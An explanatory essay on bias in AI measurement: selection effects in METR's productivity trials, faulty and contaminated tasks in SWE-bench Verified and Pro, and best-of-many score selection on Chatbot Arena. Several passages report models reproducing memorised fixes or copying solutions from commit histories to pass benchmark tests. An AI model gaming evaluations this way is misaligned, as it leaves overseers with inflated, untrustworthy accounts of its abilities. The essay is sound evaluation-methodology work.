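q × (saving on submitted tasks) + (1 − q) × (saving on withheld tasks)

Random assignment lets us estimate the saving on submitted tasks, but not q or the saving on withheld tasks. The data are missing not at random, and the withheld tasks are truncated, so running the trial with ten times as many developers would narrow the confidence interval without removing the bias.

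Developers who abandon tasks after random assignment cause a different problem, which is that the two groups of tasks become less comparable. If they give up hard tasks only when they can't use AI, the tasks that remain in the no-AI group are easier, and AI looks less useful than it is. Some developers in the follow-up were less likely to finish tasks without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. METR considered this less severe than developers withholding tasks. It can count the abandoned tasks because developers had already submitted them.

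This reasoning assumes that developers know where AI saves time. The first trial gives reason to doubt that, since developers misjudged the average effect by about 40 percentage points. If their expectations were unrelated to the real savings, the withheld tasks would resemble the submitted ones and withholding them would cause no bias. But developers can misjudge the average and still rank tasks correctly.

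METR published its data, so outsiders can look for signs of such a ranking. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a time saving of 6% over the whole follow-up sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This difference only weakly supports METR's view of the direction of the bias, since TFD did not estimate the uncertainty and chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference.

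### Bounds on the missing savings

An analyst who does not know what the withheld tasks would have shown can still calculate bounds. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach for missing outcomes in general. Suppose developers submit 60% of their tasks and AI saves 10% of the time on these. On the withheld 40%, it could save anything from 0 to 50%. The lowest and highest possible averages are:

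0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 0% = 6%

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 26%

The average saving over all tasks therefore lies between 6% and 26%. The 20-point gap equals the withheld share times the range of possible savings (0.4 × 50), so collecting more submitted tasks of the same kind would not narrow it. If developers withheld only 20% of tasks, the bounds would be 8% and 18%.

The range from 0 to 50% is an assumption. AI can't save more than 100% of the time a task takes, but it could lengthen the task without limit, so the savings have no lower bound unless one is assumed. METR's claim that its estimate is a lower bound amounts to assuming that AI saves at least as much time on withheld tasks as on submitted ones. In the example, this assumption raises the lower bound from 6% to 10% and leaves the upper bound at 26%.

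These figures count every task equally. An employer may care more about total hours, and developers have the most reason to withhold long tasks. If the withheld tasks take twice as long without AI as the others, they make up 57% of the hours, and the bounds on the total time saved widen to about 4% and 33%.

TFD applied one scenario to METR's real data, assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that their savings would have been near the top of the observed range. This raised the estimated saving from 6% to about 20%. TFD stressed that this is not a true correction. It isn't an upper bound either, because the missing savings could be larger than any in the sample.

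### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman developed a model in the 1970s that gives one number instead of a range. It describes the outcome and the selection together. For the invented case, let yᵢ be the saving on task i and wᵢ the developer's willingness to submit it:

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ

wᵢ = c + vᵢ

The developer submits the task if wᵢ is above zero. The model assumes that uᵢ and vᵢ follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, where vᵢ has a standard deviation of 1 and uᵢ one of σ. A negative ρ means that developers tend to withhold the tasks on which AI saves most. The average saving on submitted tasks is then:

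μ + ρσ × φ(c)/Φ(c)

φ and Φ have the same meaning as in the Tobit model. If developers submit 60% of tasks, c is about 0.25 and φ(c)/Φ(c) is about 0.64. Suppose that savings vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Each value of ρ then gives its own answer for μ, the average over all tasks:

| ρ | Saving on submitted tasks | Saving on withheld tasks | Saving on all tasks |
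|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| −0.5 | 10% | 26% | 16% |
| −0.9 | 10% | 39% | 22% |

All three answers lie within the bounds of 6% and 26% and are consistent with the observed 10%. To choose between them, an analyst has to estimate ρ, but METR's trial lacks the necessary data. Heckman's method starts by predicting which tasks people submit. This requires facts about the withheld tasks too, such as their forecast length, but nobody recorded them. σ is also hard to estimate because developers did each task only once, with or without AI, so nobody observed the saving on any single task.

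The method also works best with an instrumental variable, which here means one that affects only whether people submit a task. Without one, the estimate of ρ depends on the assumed normal distribution, which the analyst can't check for tasks that nobody submitted. Pay could be such a variable if METR randomly assigned different rates within one trial. The actual change from $150 to $50 can't be used this way because the AI tools improved between the two trials.

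### The replacement designs

In its announcement, METR proposed running shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse to work without AI. It could also assign AI use by developer instead of by task. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks but more reason to refuse to take part, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. METR's other proposals were to give everyone the same task, observe ordinary work, use questionnaires and build more tests of what agents can do alone.

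METR had tried observing ordinary work a week before the announcement. METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its own technical staff and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time people actually spent gave factors of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. Here the selection inflates the estimate, because people use Claude Code on tasks where they expect it to help. If someone codes for four hours at four times the normal speed and spends four more in meetings, the day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI instead of 8, a factor of only 2.5. METR therefore treats its factors as a soft upper bound. They can't be combined with the trial's lower bound into one range, because the two studies covered different people and tools.

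Even with a complete list of tasks, researchers would have to choose which ones to count. METR (2026) illustrated this in May with the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four code changes a day, each taking an hour. AI halves the time each code change takes, so the engineer now writes four documents and eight code changes a day. With AI, the original workload takes 6 hours instead of 8, a gain of 33%. The new workload takes 8 hours instead of the 12 it would take without AI, a gain of 50%. Under simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between these two figures.

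The questionnaire results fit this pattern. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the gain in value were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the survey also had a missing-data problem. METR's staff, who knew about the misjudgements in the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

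METR researchers have also used data from inside Anthropic. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast the company's models were improving, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR put the pace at nearly double that of March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. The assessment measures the progress of a whole company, including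 its choice of research projects, so it can't replace the data missing from a trial of individual developers.

On 30 November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reported a pilot of the fixed-task design. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for fine-tuning AI models run faster. METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. All participants could use AI, and they could not withhold a task because METR chose it. However, the pilot covers only one task and measures the gain from one model to the next. Estimating the gain over working without AI would also require a reliable comparison between Opus 4.6 and no AI, and METR's last trial without severe selection problems used models from early 2025.

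## SWE-bench: a coding benchmark retired by its main user

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to stop too. OpenAI had created the benchmark, which the industry widely used to show how well AI models could program. It recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July. It is hard to tell from the published scores how models' programming ability has changed, because some tasks reject correct answers, some models had been exposed to the answers, and the two tests have different scales.

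### What the benchmark measures

SWE-bench dates from 2023 and consists of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem was reported as an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and then fixed by a programmer. The AI model gets the issue description and the code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the patch fixes the issue. The second set already passes on the old code and checks that the patch has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if its patch passes every test.

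Many of the original problems had vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three per problem, and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to do these tasks was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Errors in the benchmark could therefore affect safety decisions as well as marketing.

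Most of the tasks are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that human annotators expected an experienced engineer to need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%. Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django.

Models scored close to 0% on SWE-bench at first, according to Press (2026), one of its creators. Scores on the Verified version then rose as follows:

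| Date | AI model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| Early 2025 | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% |
| August 2025 | Best model at the time | 74.9% |
| By February 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% |

These scores also depend on the scaffold, the software through which a model reads and edits files. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.2% with a custom scaffold, and GPT-4o scored 23% with a different one. Developers have also left out different problems. According to Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 problems. Omitting the other 23 could change a score by up to 4.6 percentage points, though the real effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI itself leaves out 16 problems, but omitting them would change GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard by only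 0.1 points.

Epoch AI's own series has a break in February 2026, when Epoch improved its scaffold and testing environment and raised its token limits. Scores rose significantly. Epoch retested key models, and its default graph now shows only results from the new setup.

### OpenAI's audit

The record score rose only six points in the six months before February 2026. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

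OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that were not in the description. For example, the tests for one problem import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests covered features beyond those described. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests check the fixes for three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

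OpenAI also looked for contamination, meaning that a model had seen test problems or their answers in training. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, in up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification number. OpenAI doesn't say how many problems each model recalled, so these examples don't show how much contamination raised the scores.

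GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Thirty-one problems are worth 6.2 percentage points on a 500-problem test, about as much as the record had gained in six months. Some of these successes may have been good guesses, since a model can sometimes predict the expected name from a project's conventions.

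Press rejects the claim that public data invalidates the benchmark, arguing that models would not have scored near zero at the start if they memorised answers. Those scores are good evidence that exposure to public code was not enough for early models to solve the tasks, but weaker evidence about later models, which could quote fixes word for word.

### Scores above the apparent ceiling

OpenAI found faults in 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If these were all impossible and the other 418 were sound, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had examined 40 of the 85 problems that five leading systems had all failed and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated an error rate of 5–10% for the whole benchmark, which would put the highest legitimate score at 90–95%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but its page still gives the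 5–10% estimate.

In April, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Mythos Preview, according to *SWE-bench*, an online summary of the results in the model's system card. The model failed about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI had faulted. Either most of those were merely difficult, or the model had information that the descriptions lacked.

Anthropic tested for memorisation by having a Claude model estimate the probability that each patch was memorised. If it flagged any model's patch for a problem, Anthropic removed that problem from every model's score. At the reference threshold, this removed 8–15% of problems and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The lead on Verified was 13.1 points, so the memorisation this filter detects explains at most about 27% of it. The filter mainly checks for copied code and comments, so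 it may miss cases where a model has memorised only a parameter's name and writes the rest itself.

OpenAI's audit was also more likely to find tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient, because it covered only problems that o3 often failed. A lenient test accepts bad patches, so its problem looks solved. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed patches by five AI models for 95 of the 500 problems, and would have rejected many that had passed the tests.

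These faults distort the trend in different directions. Overly strict tests flatten it because they hold back the strongest models most. Contamination makes it steeper if newer models have seen more of the answers. Near the ceiling, even a small error matters. In the forum discussion *Claude Mythos system card preview*, a commenter converted scores on Verified into time horizons. The rise from 80.8% for Opus 4.6 to 93.9% for Mythos Preview increased the estimated 50% horizon from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. The commenter had not published this method before because, without a known ceiling, the results "could really be anything".

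### The replacement and its withdrawal

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. Its paper, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), describes harder, more varied tasks based on code that models had not seen. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026 because its own probes had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

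*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a reply published the next day, agreed that many tasks in Verified were broken. But it also reported an audit of 100 random tasks from Pro and asked developers not to switch to it. The most common fault was that tests barely checked the feature they were meant to check. In one task, the tests required a wrong answer. The project's programmers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" work like "is one of", and the task used tests from before they corrected the mistake.

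Some models also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro for this reason. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of the trend on Pro, compared with a month or two on many other benchmarks, and suggests memorisation as a possible cause.

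In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of all 731 public tasks in Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher reviewed their findings and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

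By then, scores on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could have scored above 70%. Part of the explanation is lenient tests, which can accept incomplete solutions and which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. But even if only the 24.7% with other main faults were impossible, the maximum score would be 75.3%. Models must therefore have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or missing instructions, so subtracting the share of broken tasks from 100% doesn't give the maximum score.

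### Technical reasons and OpenAI's position

OpenAI also had a competitive reason to drop Verified. Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified*, an article from a news aggregator, names Anthropic's Opus 4.5 as the record holder, at 80.9%. The benchmark also seemed to suit Anthropic's models, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models did better on it than their results on other tests predicted. Brand and Denain had already called the risk of contamination high in June 2025, but OpenAI still tested GPT-5 on the benchmark that summer.

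The technical case is nevertheless strong. OpenAI identified specific faulty problems, which outsiders can check, and its evidence of contamination cast doubt on its own GPT-5.2 as well as its rivals' models. The retraction of Pro suggests that OpenAI was not just looking for a more favourable test. The retraction would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had said which model scored 80.3%, because readers could then tell whether the company gave up a good result of its own.

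The audit justifies the retirement whatever OpenAI's motives were, though competition may have influenced the timing. OpenAI could also have recalculated old scores without the 82 faulty problems. This would have continued the series and removed much of the artificial limit on scores, but it would not have removed the contamination.

Anthropic kept reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after OpenAI stopped, so a trend based on developers' own figures now covers a different group of companies. Epoch AI's own runs can help fill the gap left by OpenAI.

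### Linking two benchmarks

A switch of benchmark breaks the series. According to Clauday, Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on Verified but 45.9% on Pro, so a graph that moved from one test to the other would show a collapse in ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* offers a way to put such scores on one scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach. The expected score of model m on benchmark b follows a logistic curve, like the one METR fits to task results:

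score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If p is the score as a fraction, the formula can also take this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α_b (C_m − D_b)

The left side is the log-odds of the score. The scores alone do not determine the scale, because the predictions stay the same if the analyst adds the same number to every capability and difficulty, or doubles them all and halves the slopes. The analyst therefore picks one benchmark as an anchor and gives it a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

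Suppose three models take both an old test, which serves as the anchor, and a new one:

| Model | Old test | Capability | New test | Log-odds on new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0 | 4.7% | −3.0 |
| 2 | 73.1% | 1 | 18.2% | −1.5 |
| 3 | 88.1% | 2 | 50.0% | 0 |

Each unit of capability raises the log-odds on the new test by 1.5, so the test's slope is 1.5. Model 3 scores 50%, so the test's difficulty is 2. Two models would be enough to find these two values, and the third provides a check. Model 4 takes only the new test and scores 81.8%, which is log-odds of 1.5, so its capability is 2 + 1.5/1.5 = 3. Each model is one unit better than the last, but a graph of the raw scores that switched tests at Model 4 would fall from 88.1% to 81.8%, as if progress had reversed.

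The formula assumes a perfect model would score 100%. The next table shows what happens if 16.4% of the anchor test's tasks are impossible and the analyst doesn't know this.

| True capability | Score on a sound test | Score on the faulty test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 42% | −0.33 |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 88% | 74% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 95% | 80% | 1.36 |
| 4 | 98% | 82% | 1.52 |

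Capability rises by one unit each time, but the estimated gains shrink from 0.78 to 0.16. The faulty tasks look like a slowdown.

### When only strong models take the new test

The link depends on models scored on both tests. If Model 3 were the only one, its score of 50% would still give the new test a difficulty of 2, but the slope would be unknown. A slope of 1 would put Model 4's capability at 3.5, which is 1.5 units above Model 3's, while a slope of 3 would put it at 2.5, which is 0.5 units above. If no model had been scored on both tests, the distance between the two groups of models would be unknown. Epoch's fitting procedure would still produce a number because it penalises large values, but that number would come from the penalty, not the data.

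To increase overlap, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. A weaker rule gave similar results but more outliers. The paper warns that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. A model that later does well on one would seem more capable than it is. Selective reporting would have the opposite effect, if developers published scores on a new benchmark only for models that did unusually well on it, but the paper's check found no significant sign of this.

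Three Anthropic models have scores on both versions of SWE-bench:

| Model | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 45.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |

The first two models score almost the same on Verified, so the second adds little information about the slope. With Verified as the anchor, a line through the log-odds gives Pro a slope of about 1 and a difficulty of about 1.5. On this line, the initial frontier score of 23.3% on Pro corresponds to about 56% on Verified. But the best models had already reached 74.9% on Verified by August 2025, a month before Pro came out. Better scaffolds for Pro could explain the mismatch, as could contamination or faulty tests in either benchmark. The Pro scores for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 may also come from different setups.

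Results for older models would give a firmer link between scores on the two tests. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, has used a common setup to track progress on Pro since GPT-4o. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that CAIS checked this setup by reproducing OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4. Analysts can compare such results with the same models' scores on Verified to estimate the slope over a much wider range of ability. Both tests would still need a corrected set of problems, because adding older models' results would not repair the faulty tasks.

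## Benchmark scores that developers choose to show

OpenAI explained why it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified. A developer can also drop a benchmark from its next launch post without comment, or test several versions of a model and publish the score of only one. Either choice can make the published scores look better than the full set of results.

### Benchmarks in launch posts

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded the benchmarks that 11 major AI developers named when they announced 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% in only one release. A few were widely used, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The announcements for 27 of the 139 releases named no benchmarks.

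A benchmark reported in only one release can't show a trend. A benchmark that only one developer uses can show, at most, how that developer's models changed. Linking scores from different benchmarks, as in the previous section, doesn't solve this, because it requires models that were tested on both.

Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks less as standard measurements than as flexible tools for telling a story of progress. Their counts fit this view but also have more innocent explanations. The 139 releases include models for text, code, images, audio and video, which need different tests. Developers also replace tests once models score near the maximum. The study covers only one year, so a benchmark that it counts once may also have been used in 2024 or 2026. It also leaves out system cards, where a developer may report results that the announcement omits.

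The study can't show how many results developers withheld, because nobody outside the companies has seen them. Baack and colleagues doubt that the announcements reflect everything the developers tested.

Developers can also choose between versions of a model. *The Benchmark Trap* quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results for Meta's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". It also reports him saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. If so, perhaps no single model could achieve all the published scores.

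### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Llama 4 is also the most striking case in a study of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that began in 2023. Visitors to its website enter a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. If models A and B have scores a and b, the chance that A wins a vote is:

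1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of votes.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. From a sample of votes collected between January and March 2025, they identified 27 unreleased Meta models that Chatbot Arena had tested under anonymous labels before the launch of Llama 4. Google had 10 such models, and academic laboratories had none. Another 16 Meta models were on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. Developers did not have to publish these results.

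Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private models' scores. Their records show that Meta could pick its highest-scoring version, but not whether it did or how much it gained. They estimated the possible gain by simulating models with an average score of 1,200. The paper's figures for this gain are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20.

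They also tried the method on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The confidence intervals, roughly 21 points either way, overlap widely, so the gap is ordinary random error. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference.

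### The gain from publishing the best score

The part of the gain that comes from luck can be calculated. Suppose a developer tests k equally good versions of a model. Each measured score equals the same true score plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard error s. If the developer publishes the highest score, it will be too high by e_k × s on average, where:

e_k = ∫ t × k φ(t) Φ(t)^(k−1) dt

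The integral runs over all values of t, and φ and Φ mean the same as in the Tobit model. The term φ(t) is the density of one version's error at t standard errors, and Φ(t)^(k−1) is the probability that the other k − 1 errors are all smaller. The factor k appears because any of the k versions could score highest. For k = 10 the integral is about 1.54, so the published score of the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions is, on average, about 1.54 standard errors too high.

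When a model on Chatbot Arena faces equal opponents, the standard error of its score after n votes is roughly 347/√n, ignoring ties and uncertainty about the opponents. This gives 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. Each vote is like a coin toss with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each extra point of score raises the chance of winning by about 0.00144, so the standard error is 0.5/(0.00144 × √n).

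| Versions tested | Gain in standard errors | Gain after 1,000 votes each | Gain after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

An analyst who knows how many versions a developer tested can subtract the gain from reporting only the best one. If the best of ten versions scores 1,300 after 1,000 votes each, the corrected score is 1,283. Without the number of versions, the right correction could be anything from 0 to 25 points or more.

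The gain distorts a trend only if the number of versions tested changes. Suppose a developer tests 1 version of its first model, 10 of its second and 50 of its third, with 1,000 votes each, and the true score rises by 10 points with each new model. On average, the second model's published score will be 27 points above the first model's, and the third's will be 45 points above the first's, although the true rise from first to third is 20 points. If the developer had tested 10 versions of each model, all three scores would have been 17 points too high on average, and the trend would have been correct.

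Real versions of a model also differ in quality. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true scores. The best measured score exceeds the average version's true score by e_k × √(τ² + s²). A fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) of this gain is real, because the developer has found a better version, and the rest is luck. With ten versions and both τ and s at 11 points, the gain is 24 points, half of it real, so the analyst should subtract 12 points instead of 17. To estimate τ, the analyst needs the scores of the unpublished versions, not just their number.

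### The operators' reply and the new rules

Arena, the company that now runs the leaderboard, rejected the simulated gain because it depended on the spread between versions, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. By the formula above, their two figures imply spreads of about 65 and 27 points. With a measurement error of 11 points, even the smaller spread would mean that more than 80% of the gain came from finding a better version. The technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that this is not a flaw, because part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best model.

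In Arena's own simulation, luck added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple formula gives 14 points for the same case, so Arena's figure is plausible. Arena also pointed out that the bias fades as new votes come in.

The reply is convincing about the size of the error in one model's score, but less so about comparisons between developers. A developer that tests 27 versions has many more chances to find one that Arena's voters like than a developer that tests one, and appeal to voters is only part of a model's quality. In April 2025, Arena wrote in a statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was a version customised for human preference. Arena then added the version that Meta had released for download.

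Arena also denied that private testing was a secret policy. LMSYS (2024), the group then behind the leaderboard, had published rules that covered unreleased models. Arena said any developer could submit as many versions as the system had room for. But in the same reply it promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the main problem, that a company could test dozens of models and publish only the best score.

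LMArena, now called Arena, changed its rules on 8 September 2025. The new policy allows every developer to test several versions of a model. If a model took part in private tests, Arena marks its score "preliminary" until the model has collected enough votes after its release. Arena had first planned to mark scores only when a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once. The version of the policy last updated on 30 April 2026 keeps the mark.

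New votes reduce the part of the gain that comes from luck. Suppose the best of ten versions starts with 1,000 private votes and an average bias of 17 points. After 2,000 new votes, the old votes make up a third of the total, and the bias falls to about 6 points. A score based only on new votes would not have this bias. But under the September policy, Arena still sends the private results only to the developer, so readers don't learn how many versions the developer tested or how they scored. By May 2025, Arena had counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models, compared with more than 400 public models.

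Singh and colleagues also found that 205 models on the leaderboard had almost stopped appearing in votes without any notice, while the official list of retired models contained 47. Of these 205 models, 64% were open models, which anyone can download. When a model is no longer compared with new opponents, its score depends on old matches and becomes less reliable. The September policy includes a public list of all retired models.

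### Leads that survive hidden tests

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, partly get around the unknown number of versions by asking how many hidden tests it would take to make luck a plausible explanation for a published lead. The idea comes from the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who calculated in 1979 how many unpublished failures would be needed to overturn a set of published findings.

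Their main example is the top entry on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on six benchmarks. It led its competitor by 2.61 standard errors. An equally good model would show such a lead in a single test with a probability of about 0.0045. With several tests, the probability of at least one such lead is at most 0.0045 times the number of tests, which stays below the usual limit of 0.05 for up to 11 tests.

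This limit is stricter than necessary, because versions of one model tend to make mistakes on the same questions. An error that all versions share can't help a developer choose between them. If the errors have correlation ρ, the average gain shrinks to e_k × s × √(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0.5, the gain from ten versions falls from 1.54 standard errors to 1.09.

Yang and Chen measured such correlations in families of related public models and, using these values, found that the top entry's lead could survive 13 to 17 hidden versions. For the lead to survive 27, the number Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, every pair of versions would need a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs. Nobody outside the developer can check whether hidden versions are this closely correlated, because correlations in public families of models may differ from those in private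 ones.

For most entries, hidden versions hardly matter because the leads are too small to be statistically significant. Yang and Chen examined 394 cases in which one developer's model ranked directly above another's. Even without a correction for hidden tests, only three of these leads were significant.

### Reruns of GPQA Diamond

Some evidence also suggests that published scores are mostly accurate. Epoch AI compared eight developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond with its own runs of the same models. It used each developer's best-performing model among those for which it had results.

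| AI model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Epoch divided each difference by the standard error of its own score, which was between 2 and 3.2 percentage points. A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 would have been significant at the 5% level. The largest result was 1, for Llama 4 Maverick, so Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

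The test can miss moderate exaggeration. With a standard error of 2.7 points, a difference has to exceed 5.3 points to be significant. If a developer's score is 3 points too high, the test detects it only about 20% of the time. If the developer ran the benchmark ten times, with errors as large as Epoch's on each run, and published the best score, the test would detect the exaggeration only about a third of the time.

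Combining the models gives a more sensitive test. Mistral had not published a score for Mistral Large, so that score came from another evaluator. Of the seven scores that developers published, six are higher than Epoch's. If developers' scores were equally likely to be above or below Epoch's, at least six of seven would be above about 6% of the time. The average difference is 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1 point, so the data are consistent with anything from no exaggeration to an average exaggeration of up to 3 points. Developers may also have used better prompts or settings than Epoch, which would explain a small difference without any selection.

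Epoch checked only published scores, so even a perfect match would not rule out selective publication. Rerunning the test also doesn't reveal contamination, because a model that memorised the answers will give them again.

### Reported and unreported benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes closer to testing the choice of benchmarks. The study divided benchmarks from 2024 or later into nine that at least one of eight large developers had reported and ten that none of them had. It then used the linking model described in the previous section to estimate each model's capability separately from each group. If developers had tuned their models to the reported benchmarks, or published only flattering results on them, the estimates from the reported group should be higher.

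They were higher by 0.12 units on average, equal to two or three months of progress. To test this difference, the researchers divided the benchmarks at random 100 times for each of 20 choices of anchor benchmark. On average, 22% of the random divisions produced a difference at least as large. The share ranged from 10% to 37% depending on the anchor, so none of the results was significant at the 5% level.

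With only 19 benchmarks, though, the random differences were large. If they follow a normal distribution, the real difference would have had to be about 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to reach significance. The study is therefore evidence against a large effect, but it could easily have missed a bias of two or three months.

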